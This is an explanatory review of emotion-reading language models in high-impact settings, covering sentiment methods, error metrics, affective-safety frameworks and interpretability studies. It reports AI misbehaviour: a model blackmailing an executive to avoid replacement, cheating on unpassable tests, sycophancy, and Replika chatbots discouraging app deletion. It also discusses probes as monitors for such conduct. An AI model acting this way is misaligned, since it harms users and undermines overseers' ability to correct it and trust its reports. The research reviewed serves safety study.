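# The safety of language models that read human emotion in high-impact settings

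## What are sentiment-capable language models, and why is their use a safety matter?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to process and produce text. A sentiment-capable language model can infer people's feelings or attitudes from what they write. Some developers train models specifically for this task on examples that people have labelled with emotions. The general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learned to do this during their ordinary training.

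The parent field, sentiment analysis, began around 2000 with programs that sorted customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, describes how the task then widened to include attitudes of every kind and writers' emotional states, but kept its name. The main reason to treat the technique as a safety matter is that clinics, employers and bereaved people now rely on it, and mistakes in these settings can do much more harm than misreading a film review.

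### Sentiment, emotion, mood and affect

Affect is the general term for emotions, moods and feelings. Sentiment is a narrower term for the positive, negative or neutral attitude that a text expresses. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) also records a looser usage, in which sentiment means any opinion that a text conveys, but the narrow sense is more useful here.

*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) distinguishes emotion from mood using the work of the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who sorted affective states by how long they last, how intense they are and how closely they are tied to a trigger. Anger at a cancelled flight is an emotion because it is brief, intense and directed at a specific event. A gloomy week with no particular cause is a mood. Liking an airline is an attitude, which is milder than an emotion and lasts much longer. Early review-sorting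 programs tried to capture attitudes.

Researchers often treat these as the same thing, as Hasan and Bunescu complain of earlier surveys in their field. This confusion causes practical problems. *ESC* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, uses the psychological concept of core affect, an elementary blend of valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Sentiment captures only valence. A panicking patient and a bored one are therefore both labelled "negative", and a nurse can't use the score to decide whom to call back first.

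*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes the emotion a writer feels, the emotion the writer is trying to convey and the emotion a reader perceives. These often coincide, but a person can write "fine, thanks" in despair. Most labelled data come from annotators who did not write the text, so the labels record perceived emotion. An inference can therefore be sound about what the words convey and still be wrong about what the writer feels. Mohammad argues that neither a machine nor another person can fully determine someone's inner state, and that no system should claim to.

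### A message about grief with no word for grief

The simplest sentiment scorer uses a word list. Its makers give each word a value (in Mohammad's examples, *delighted* is positive, *death* negative and *furniture* neutral), and the program looks up each word in a message and combines the values. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) opens with a short scene on which this method fails. A kitchen table is laid for two, one plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photograph and a small urn stand opposite a woman's chair.

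Keeman's word-list scorer computes polarity as (P − N)/(P + N), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative words. The scene contains no emotion words, and only one of its words, *cold*, is on the list. If *cold* counts as negative, the formula gives (0 − 1)/(0 + 1) = −1, the most negative score possible, based only on a word that describes the coffee's temperature. Keeman's procedure disregards a result based on so little evidence and classifies the text as invisible to the method.

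*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a later and larger collection, is more informative than a single scene, which could be a fluke. It contains 192 vignettes that each evoke one of eight emotions without naming it, and each has a matching neutral version. In one pair, a father reviews his daughter's college fund statement. In the emotional version, his brother has emptied the account; in the neutral version, the balance has grown by four percent. The people, objects and approximate length stay the same. VADER, a popular word-list scorer, gave the grief vignettes a slightly positive median score (+0.058) and the amazement vignettes a clearly negative one (−0.450). The sign was wrong or misleading for six of the eight emotions because VADER responded to words describing the situation, such as *died* or *approved*.

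A language model computes a representation of each word from the words around it, so *urn* can carry a meaning beside a photograph and an untouched plate that its dictionary entry lacks. Keeman ran a small model of this type, which its developer had trained to sort text into seven emotion classes, on the same vignettes. On average, it gave the emotional versions a 0.44 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for the neutral versions. It identified the correct emotion only 5.2% of the time, below the 14.3% expected from guessing and the 82.5% it reached on texts that name the emotion. Part of that failure may be due to a mismatch between the eight target emotions and the seven available labels. Larger general-purpose models seem to do much better, at least when researchers examine their internal activations.

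All of this evidence comes from one clinical psychologist's vignettes, which are in English and in the third person, whereas a distressed person usually writes to a chatbot in the first person. Still, the contrast between the word list and language models gives a fair idea of what changed. Anyone can find the word list's mistake by looking up *cold*, but a language model has no such entry to check, and its mistake may appear in a fluent and sympathetic reply.

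### Labelling, adapting and changing

How a system uses an emotion inference matters as much as how it makes one. A system that labels emotion gives someone else a judgement about a person's feelings, and that person may never see the label and so have no chance to correct it. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) lists human resources, health, education and security among the fields where organisations deploy affect recognition, though its list covers systems that analyse faces and voices as well as text.

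A label can harm a person even when it is accurate. Mohammad's ethics sheet gives the example of an insurer that raises someone's premium because a system has inferred a mental-health condition from their social media posts. He considers this inappropriate whether or not the inference is correct. The example illustrates misuse and is not a documented case.

A model can adapt its reply to a user's emotion without passing its reading of that emotion to anyone else. Companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or partners, constantly adapt their replies in this way. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of real conversation logs, found that such chatbots mirror their users' joy, sadness and anger in real time. This can cause harm even when the chatbot reads the emotion correctly. The same study describes companions that mirror and amplify toxic behaviour started by the user, where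 mirroring is the wrong response.

Some systems go further and try to change how a person feels. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) report in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that chatbots on the companion app Replika have directly dissuaded users from deleting the app. The aim can also be benign, as when a support chatbot tries to calm someone down. The safety concern depends on whose aim it is and whether the person asked for it. Reading a person's emotions accurately does not protect them from manipulation, because a manipulative appeal works better when the reading is correct.

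These functions overlap, since a reply that mirrors sadness will usually deepen or relieve it. They are still worth distinguishing because error rates, though a large part of what one needs to know about a system that labels people, are of very little use for judging what a companion chatbot does to its users.

A deployment is high-impact when the system's reading or reply can change a person's health, livelihood, education, liberty or close relationships. This depends partly on how the software is used. A classifier that a company runs over ten thousand product reviews becomes high-impact when the company runs it over one employee's emails. Mohammad similarly distinguishes aggregate from individual use, because errors tend to average out across a large group, while a judgement about one person often rests on very little information about them and relies on patterns from other people. He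 concludes that organisations should not deploy existing systems where their decisions could damage people's lives, and he is more comfortable with an assistive role in which a clinician weighs the output against other evidence. A deployment can also be high-impact without a formal decision, since a chatbot's answer to someone in crisis can affect that person's health.

### Counting the mistakes

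Suppose a system screens messages from 1,000 people for signs of distress, and 100 of those people are actually distressed.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System flags the person | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| System does not flag the person | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 80 of 170, or about 47%. So more than half of the people this system flags are not distressed, even though its sensitivity and specificity seem fairly high, and that share rises as distress gets rarer.

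The problem is not visible in the system's overall accuracy. The system classifies 890 of 1,000 people correctly, or 89%, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly, or 90%.

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. For these systems, calibration also matters, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated system gives each person in a group a 70% chance of being distressed, about 70% of them are. If the system in the table attached a probability of 80% to each of its flags, it would be badly overconfident, since only 47% of them are correct. Designers sometimes want a system to abstain, or give no reading, when it is too uncertain, and this works only if its stated uncertainty is accurate.

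Every figure above depends on a ground truth, the labels used to score the system. To decide who counts as "distressed", evaluators can ask the people who wrote the messages or outside annotators, and the two methods will label some people differently. A system can agree well with the annotators but poorly with the writers.

### The case for affective safety

Error measures capture the risks of labelling reasonably well, but they capture little of the harm done when a companion reads its user correctly and makes the user's life worse. Ifländer and colleagues focus on harms of this kind in their June 2026 paper, which proposes "affective safety" as a separate class of concern. Affective safety covers risks that would not exist, or would take a fundamentally different form, if emotion were not central to human life and thought.

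They define an affective harm as an effect of an AI system on someone's emotional states or functioning that sets back the person's psychological wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy, weakens their capacity to regulate their own emotions, or affects their ability to act in the world as themselves. Under this definition, such an effect counts "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". A system is affectively unsafe if it infers, represents, optimises over or influences emotional states and causes harm by doing so under normal conditions of use.

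Affective self-alienation is the most novel of the three types of harm they describe, and the hardest to define. A person's emotional responses gradually become estranged from their own history of judging and caring about things. Suppose that someone talks over every quarrel for a year with a chatbot that always validates them, and comes to feel wronged more quickly than before. The feeling is real and seems entirely their own. But on this account, emotions also govern what people notice, so the person may no longer register the considerations that would once have calmed them, and may therefore not notice the harm.

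Fairness and bias harms arise when a system systematically attributes certain emotions to certain social groups. Ifländer and colleagues argue that this goes beyond ordinary algorithmic bias, because people who expect to be misread may censor what they express, or even what they let themselves feel. Relational harms arise when users become attached to a system that has no stake in the relationship, lose the habit of working through conflict with other people, or withdraw from friends and relatives. Those friends and relatives may be harmed too, even though they never used the system.

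The taxonomy sorts harms by function, locus and time. Function covers affect detection, emotion elicitation (such as a recommendation feed that stirs up anger) and interaction, which combines detection and elicitation within a continuing relationship. Locus is who is harmed, whether an individual, a group, a third party or society. Time runs from a single exchange through many exchanges to long-term change. A system that misclassifies one job applicant causes a harm of detection, to an individual, in a single exchange. If employees learn over the years to police their own tone because software monitors it, the function is still detection, but the harm is long-term and approaches self-alienation. When a chatbot sides with a user against a spouse, it harms a third party through interaction. Ifländer and colleagues argue that harms to groups and societies differ in kind from harms to individuals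 and are not merely sums of them.

### Does it need a category of its own?

The qualification about unrecognised harm could be criticised as paternalistic. Suppose a woman reports that nightly conversations with an AI companion have made her happier, and a researcher answers that she has become estranged from her own feelings without noticing. Her contentment can't count against his claim, because if self-alienation conceals itself, we would expect her to feel content whether or not he is right. *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' attitudes to love between humans and AI, found a similar concern about overreach. Participants favoured ethical guidelines and government oversight, but also wanted freedom to form these bonds "without excessive control".

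Ifländer and colleagues have a respectable philosophical precedent for counting harms that people do not notice. Philosophers write about adaptive preferences, which are desires that people adjust to fit their circumstances. Someone who has stopped wanting what they cannot have may still have lost something. Medicine also regards high blood pressure as harmful whether or not the patient feels it, but doctors can measure blood pressure. Ifländer and colleagues concede that their field still needs metrics for dependency and the erosion of autonomy, and that what users say at the time is not enough to establish the ground truth. Until such measures exist, the possibility of unnoticed harm is a better reason to study people over long periods than to overrule them.

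The definition is also very broad. Read literally, it could include a chatbot that correctly tells a man his business will fail, if the news affects him badly enough. A developer who tried to avoid every such effect would end up with a sycophantic model, one that tends to validate users regardless of accuracy. Ifländer and colleagues themselves identify sycophancy as one of the main causes of harm.

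Another possible objection is that existing frameworks already cover most of these concerns. Mohammad's 2021 ethics sheet lists fifty considerations, including privacy, discrimination, manipulation and harms that occur even when a system works as designed. Ifländer and colleagues' table of harms includes privacy violations in every row for detection, along with the reproduction of societal biases. In Europe, the law firm Cooley (2024) notes that the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, extends the concept of safety to mental-health risks. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new product liability directive treats software as a product and allows compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health", for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

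Ifländer and colleagues also criticize the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, for treating emotional harms as peripheral. This criticism applies less to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has a passage on emotional dependence and cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

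Ifländer and colleagues argue that checks on single outputs miss cumulative and relational harms. Content moderation flags individual messages. In the usual training method, human raters compare individual responses and tend to reward warmth and agreement, but no one assesses the effect of six months of conversation. A series of replies can do damage even when each one is unobjectionable. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, observes that earlier safety studies tested responses to discrete high-risk prompts, while safety also depends on how a relationship develops and how a user can leave it. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) makes a similar point about safety systems that look for overt dangers such as self-harm but miss patterns that build up over weeks or months.

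This reply is persuasive about testing, but it does not show that existing frameworks cannot be extended. Many hazards are cumulative, and regulators already limit exposure to noise and dust over time without a new theory of safety. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* attempts such an extension. It defines five dimensions of problematic companionship and presents a supervisory layer to detect them, but evaluates that layer on only 100 synthetic conversations.

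The case for a separate category looks weakest for detection, where privacy and discrimination rules address most of the listed harms. It looks strongest for sustained interaction, because a user who slowly loses touch with their own feelings has no medically recognised injury, and a friend whom the user gradually drops usually has none either.

### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk and colleagues had addressed the same subject in February 2025 from the perspective of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want or what they ought to do. In conventional alignment, developers specify human goals (the reward function), and then someone judges whether the system meets them (the reward signal). To keep the problem tractable, researchers usually assume that the goals are stable and independent of the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that a sustained relationship with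 a chatbot undermines both steps by changing what the user wants and how the user perceives and rates the system. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system with human goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

The characteristic failure is "social reward hacking". Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the system's designers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses relational cues such as flattery to shape the user's preferences and perceptions. It gets longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings while harming the user's long-term wellbeing.

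Kirk and colleagues connect Replika's appeals against deletion to corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down a system without resistance. Users' attachment can stop people from modifying or shutting down a system even when the system makes no appeal. Users have reported heartbreak after policy changes and grief when companion services closed.

Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas within one person, rather than listing harms as Ifländer and colleagues do. An AI companion might satisfy what its user wants today or challenge the user to support long-term growth. It might help with decisions while reshaping the preferences behind them, which makes it hard to tell when a choice is still the user's own. It might relieve loneliness while making human company seem like too much trouble. These dilemmas correspond, in order, to competence, autonomy and relatedness,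 which are needs in an established psychological theory.

Ifländer and colleagues say that this proposal goes further than other earlier work, but object that it addresses how systems should relate to users without settling which effects are impermissible. The objection is fair, although their own taxonomy sorts harms into kinds without setting a threshold either. Their work is broader in scope. Socioaffective alignment has little to offer an employee whose emails a program scores for mood, because the employee has no relationship with the program.

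Kirk and colleagues have the better answer on paternalism. They want systems that help users notice relational dynamics which they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". Users can then judge those dynamics for themselves, with better information. But somebody whose feelings a system has reshaped may endorse the result on reflection too. Researchers could ask people what they want from a companion before they start, ask again after some weeks away from it, and compare the answers. Such evidence was scarce when Kirk and colleagues wrote, because much of what researchers knew about how people respond to computers, from early machines to modern language models, came from single-session experiments.

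## How do language models detect and use emotion?

A general-purpose language model learns to connect an untouched plate beside an urn with grief while learning to predict the next word, not from a rule written by a programmer. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this training would produce such a connection. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, and a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents people's emotions will predict their words better. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, tested this idea by examining the internal workings of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, as others in this area have done with language models.

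### Recording, probing and intervening

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The smallest models in Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* have 16 layers and 2,048 activations per token at each layer. Researchers begin by feeding a model texts whose emotional content they already know and recording the activations, often at the final token, when the model has processed the whole text.

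They then train a probe, a simple classifier separate from the model, on these recordings. The probe usually multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. A high score means the probe classifies the text as emotional. Researchers fit the weights on some of the texts and test the probe on the rest.

If a probe can accurately predict emotion from a model's activations, then the activations contain information about emotion, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer.

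To test whether activations affect a model's output, researchers keep the text the same and change the activations. They can set some activations to zero (ablation, or knockout), copy them in from a run on a different text (activation patching), or push them along a chosen direction (steering). Steering replaces the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**, where **v** is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If the output changes, the altered activations must have affected it. Since almost any large disturbance can change a model's output, careful researchers also test random directions as a control. Steering may also produce effects that the activations don't usually have.

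### Detecting emotion and naming it

Earlier studies had reported "emotion circuits" inside language models, but according to Keeman they had all used texts full of emotion words such as *devastated*, so the circuits might have responded only to those words. Keeman therefore wrote 96 vignettes without emotion words, four for each of eight emotions in each of three settings. Grief, for instance, appears as a bereavement, a ruined career and a broken relationship. Another 96 texts covered the same topics without emotional content, and 80 crowdsourced texts with explicit emotion words served as a comparison.

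The six models came from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Keeman tested each in a base version, which had only learned to predict text, and an instruct version, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions.

The results use a measure called AUROC. If someone draws one emotional text and one neutral text at random, the AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the emotional text the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For eight emotions, researchers usually average comparisons of this kind across the emotions. These are the best probe scores that Keeman reports:

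| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without emotion words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 1B instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

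Every model detected emotion almost perfectly, and reached that level within the first 9 to 38% of its layers. Naming the emotion was harder. Without emotion words, naming scores fell by about 5 to 7% in the smallest models and by 1 to 2% in the larger ones. Keeman compares the naming scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which is the chance of picking the right emotion out of eight. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would give about 0.5, but they are high even against that baseline.

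The emotional vignettes may have been more vivid than the neutral texts, and the probe could have been detecting that instead of emotion. To check this, Keeman wrote 24 neutral passages rich in sensory detail, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and ran an already trained probe on them in the smallest instruct model. The probe classified none of them as emotional. Their average probability of being emotional was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes, and the highest was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. This is fairly good evidence that the probe wasn't just detecting vividness. But Keeman also kept human stakes, urgency and danger out of these passages, so the probe may be detecting that something in the text matters to somebody, rather than that somebody is upset.

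The interventions are harder to interpret. In the smallest instruct model, disabling one attention layer (a component that moves information between tokens) cut accuracy at naming emotions by 52.5% when the text contained emotion words and by 91.7% when it did not. This suggests that the model uses emotion words as a shortcut. In the larger models, disabling a single layer rarely reduced accuracy nearly as much.

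Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes without them. The paper counts this patching as successful if it shifts the model's prediction towards the emotion of the source text. Patching succeeded in all 17 pairs where the text and vignette had different emotions, and in 75 to 87.5% of cases where they had the same emotion, though there were only eight such pairs. Keeman concludes that a patch transfers a general signal of emotional importance and not a particular emotion. However, the results point to the opposite conclusion, because a patch from a rage text succeeds in a grief vignette only if it shifts the prediction towards rage.

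Keeman, who was also the only writer of the vignettes, acknowledges that no independent panel checked them and that the results may not extend to much larger models. The study also tested whether activations group by emotion rather than by topic. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction, although with so few vignettes they had little chance of reaching significance.

Keeman suggests that even a model with 1 billion parameters would reliably detect distress that a user expresses to a crisis chatbot without using emotion words. For safety, the biggest limit is that a probe Keeman had trained for the purpose did the detecting in the experiment. A chatbot built on the same model could still send a cheerful reply, and the study did not examine replies.

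### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues did examine replies, in a commercial model that was among the most capable of its time. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, such as *happy* or *desperate*. It wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token so that the emotion had time to appear, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The difference is the "emotion vector". They then removed from it the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

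These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotion words. In one test, a user feels great after a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user still expressed relief. The model was representing the danger of the situation, as one would want a nurse to do, rather than the user's feeling.

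The vectors mostly reflect the user's emotion during the user's message, but just before the reply they reflect the emotional tone of the reply to come. Across eight test messages, the readings at these two points had a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. Readings just before the reply predicted its tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, including one where the user complained that the last answer had been a waste of time.

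Steering changed what the model did. The researchers had it play a company's email assistant that discovers the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the test too readily. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. A small push along the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and an equal push along the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

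In seven programming tasks, no legitimate solution could pass the tests, so the model could either cheat or report that it had failed. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from desperation, and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards desperation. Steering also changed the model's stated preferences among activities.

The sycophancy results matter most to people who confide in chatbots. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, the model politely attributed this to coincidence and proposed a way to test it. When steered toward "loving", it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint more. When steered away from "loving", it rejected the belief more bluntly, and when steered away from "calm", it swore and told the user that they were having a breakdown.

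Across the whole sycophancy test, pushing the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and pushing it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. A developer who reduced a model's warmth to stop it flattering users would therefore probably make it unkind. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that emotion vectors are only one influence on such behaviour.

### Representing an emotion and having one

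None of these experiments shows that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and they stress that the term does not imply subjective experience.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, so a fear vector does not necessarily mean that the model itself is afraid. Human writing contains many relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model could learn these relations without having emotions. Steering, which changes a model's internal representations, does not refute this explanation. A model uses representations of meaning to predict text, so changing them would change the text whether or not the model has emotions. Better evidence of emotion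 would be an internal structure that tracks the model's own history and that the emotion concepts in its training text cannot fully explain.

The results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this cautious reading. The same vectors represent the emotions of users, invented characters and the assistant, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state of the assistant's own in the activations. Protecting users does not require knowing whether the model feels desperate, because pushing it towards desperation made cheating more common.

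### What a single direction or a list of emotions misses

Some researchers represent sentiment as one direction in the activations that runs from negative to positive. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a direction captures. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to create 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. The model then wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (such as formal and restrained) and four for different audiences (such as specialists and children), for a total of 3,536 texts.

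For each pair of texts, they subtracted the activations of the negative version from those of the positive version, then averaged these differences to get a shared sentiment direction. In all three models tested, the average difference on new events pointed in almost the same direction as the shared one, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. But the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. Both results can be true because averaging cancels out what is specific to each pair.

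Tone and audience explain part of the remainder. When Du and colleagues erased a small component associated with tone, their measures of tone structure fell by about half, while random erasures of the same size had almost no effect. They also steered a Llama model from one tone to another, and the steered model kept the good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 sentences.

Such probes can still be useful, since a single direction might separate positive from negative texts well. But a sentiment score leaves out much of how somebody expresses a complaint, which can matter when a stoical patient understates a serious problem. Another language model wrote all the texts, and real complaints may be less orderly.

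A fixed list of emotions may draw finer distinctions than those that stand out in a model's activations. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied seven models on 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled by annotators with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. An algorithm grouped the models' activations without using the labels. In every model the clearest grouping had two clusters, which roughly separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84%. Fear and nervousness overlapped heavily, as did grief and sadness.

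Probes trained on the 28 labels could still recover some of the finer distinctions, with a macro F1 of 0.36 to 0.40 out of a possible 1. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and macro F1 averages it across the categories so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. The models named the correct emotion only 8 to 16% of the time when they were not given a list of labels, partly because they used words that were not on the list. One model answered "Positive Emotional State" for a comment that annotators had labelled *love*.

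Iyer and colleagues call this "overcompression", but only relative to that set of labels. Annotators agree relatively poorly about *nervousness*, so some of the blurring may come from the labels. The study also shows why the claim that a model "represents grief" is ambiguous. It may mean that a probe can recover grief from the activations, that texts about grief form a distinct group, or that a representation of grief affects what the model writes.

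In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activations into more interpretable features. They tested seven models on 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, removing features and measuring how the model's answer changed. Recognizing fear depended on a few strong features, while recognizing disgust depended on many weaker ones, some of them shared with anger. When they patched disgust features into the model's activations for other texts, its answer often changed to anger.

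Shu and colleagues then adjusted the strength of about 250 features per model. This raised the average F1 for disgust from 0.42 to 0.68 and the macro F1 for all six emotions from 0.60 to 0.70, with smaller gains on two outside datasets. So the way a model represents an emotion causes some of its misreadings, and developers can partly correct them. But people who are disgusted are often angry too, and the researchers could not fully separate this real overlap from a fault in the models.

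### Acting on emotion without an emotion feature

In Keeman's study, base models separated emotional from neutral texts as well as the instruct versions did, which suggests that the ability comes from ordinary training on text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training made gloomy and restrained emotions more active before replies and exuberant ones less active, but kept much of the original pattern. A company can therefore sell a product that responds to emotion without having decided to build one or included emotion recognition in its specification.

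Emotional context can carry over into a request about something else. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then asks in identical words for help planning an anniversary party. Just before the reply, the model's "happy" vector was substantially more active when the marriage was going well. Such carry-over is merely tactful when planning a party, but it could do harm if a benefits office used a general-purpose model to explain its decisions. A claimant who sounds desperate might get a gentler and vaguer explanation of a refusal than a calm claimant with the same case, and might not realise that there is a right of appeal. No one at the office would have chosen to treat the two claimants differently, and no record would contain an emotion label.

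Two kinds of experiment make it plausible that a user's distress could worsen a model's advice, but they do not show how often it does. In one, the wording of a user's message changes the model's emotion vectors before it replies. In the other, researchers change the vectors artificially, which alters how honestly the model answers. Any organisation could test for the effect directly before deployment, without access to the model's activations, by sending the same request in calm and in distressed wording and comparing the facts and options in the replies.

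### Could internal signals serve as monitors?

An internal monitor would run a probe during real conversations and raise an alert when the probe's reading crossed a threshold. Keeman proposes tracking emotional significance this way but does not test it. The programming tasks provide the best argument for the idea. When the researchers pushed Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation, it cheated more often, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone who checked only the text would have missed it. This was an easy case for a probe, though, because the researchers had added the desperation themselves.

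Monitoring a user's emotions would be harder because the vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, not one person's state over time. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even if the speaker never expresses it. On artificial dialogues, the probe was right 39 to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. On natural documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. A monitor built from these vectors could easily miss a user's slowly growing dependence on a companion chatbot. It might also confuse a bereaved user with a novelist writing a funeral scene, since the vectors respond to fictional characters' emotions too.

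Keeman's probe raised no false alarms on the 24 vivid neutral passages, but 24 passages are too few to tell whether its true false-alarm rate is near zero or as high as about 12%. If the rate were 12% and 1% of messages were emotionally significant, only about 8% of the probe's alerts would be correct, even if it caught every significant message.

A probe that works on one model may fail on another. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) notes that most earlier steering studies worked within individual models and give limited evidence that their results transfer. A company would therefore need to revalidate its monitor whenever it changed models. Outsiders generally can't check a monitor on a closed commercial model because they have no access to its activations. A low reading also doesn't prove that the emotion is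 absent, since simple probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Shu and colleagues warn that interpretability methods can create a false sense of transparency.

Monitoring users would also mean labelling their emotions. Iyer and colleagues mention surveillance and automated decisions in healthcare and employment as possible misuses, and advise against using the distinctions they studied to judge individuals.

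For now, internal signals seem more useful for testing models before release than for monitoring users. Researchers could check, for example, whether activation of the "loving" vector rises when a model gives in to a false belief, without reading anyone's private messages. Before using these signals to monitor real users, a company should compare the monitor's alerts with what users report feeling. It should also show that the monitor works better than a classifier that reads only the messages, since outsiders can check such a classifier more easily.

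## How accurate are the readings, and whose feelings are misread?

Writers and outside annotators can disagree about what a message expresses, and a clinician who assesses the writer can give a third answer.

Suppose a widower writes to his doctor's surgery: "Third week of waking at four. I've alphabetised the spice rack, so somebody's benefiting. Could I have something to help me sleep?" Two of three annotators choose *amusement* and the third chooses *neutral*, so the majority label is *amusement*. He tells a researcher that evening that he felt ashamed of bothering the doctor. A clinician interviews him and finds that he is depressed. A model that answers "amusement" agrees with the annotators but not with the man's own account. The clinician's finding doesn't show which is correct, because depression is a condition, not a momentary emotion, and a depressed man can feel ashamed or amused.

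The right answer to use depends on the purpose. Annotators can establish how a message comes across to strangers, which is enough for a shop that sorts complaints by tone. The man's own report is the best evidence of what he felt, although people sometimes can't or don't want to name a feeling. The surgery mostly needs the clinical answer, which emotion labels don't provide.

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 earlier emotion datasets, only one of which has labels from the writers themselves. A model's score on the other 13 shows how well it predicts strangers' impressions of what the writers felt. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A vendor who advertises such a score as accuracy at detecting feelings is claiming something that these 13 datasets don't test.

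The models may also read emotion in a text more as an outside reader would than as its writer would. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used texts that both their writers and outside readers had labelled, and found that GPT-4 agreed more closely with the readers. The researchers also used 200 short stories, each written by psychologists to evoke one of 20 emotions. People picked the intended emotion 65% of the time. GPT-4 rated each story on features such as how pleasant the event was and whether the character had caused it. A classifier using ten of these ratings identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% when it used people's ratings.

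Part of that gap arises because GPT-4 acts as one very consistent rater, while people vary. But a model that fits the textbook account of emotion better than people do could predict well how students usually feel after failing an exam and still misread a student who is relieved. Tak and Gratch suggest that an average observer's view may suit many applications, though a model for personal therapy would have to track what the individual feels. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may differ.

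### Is there one right label?

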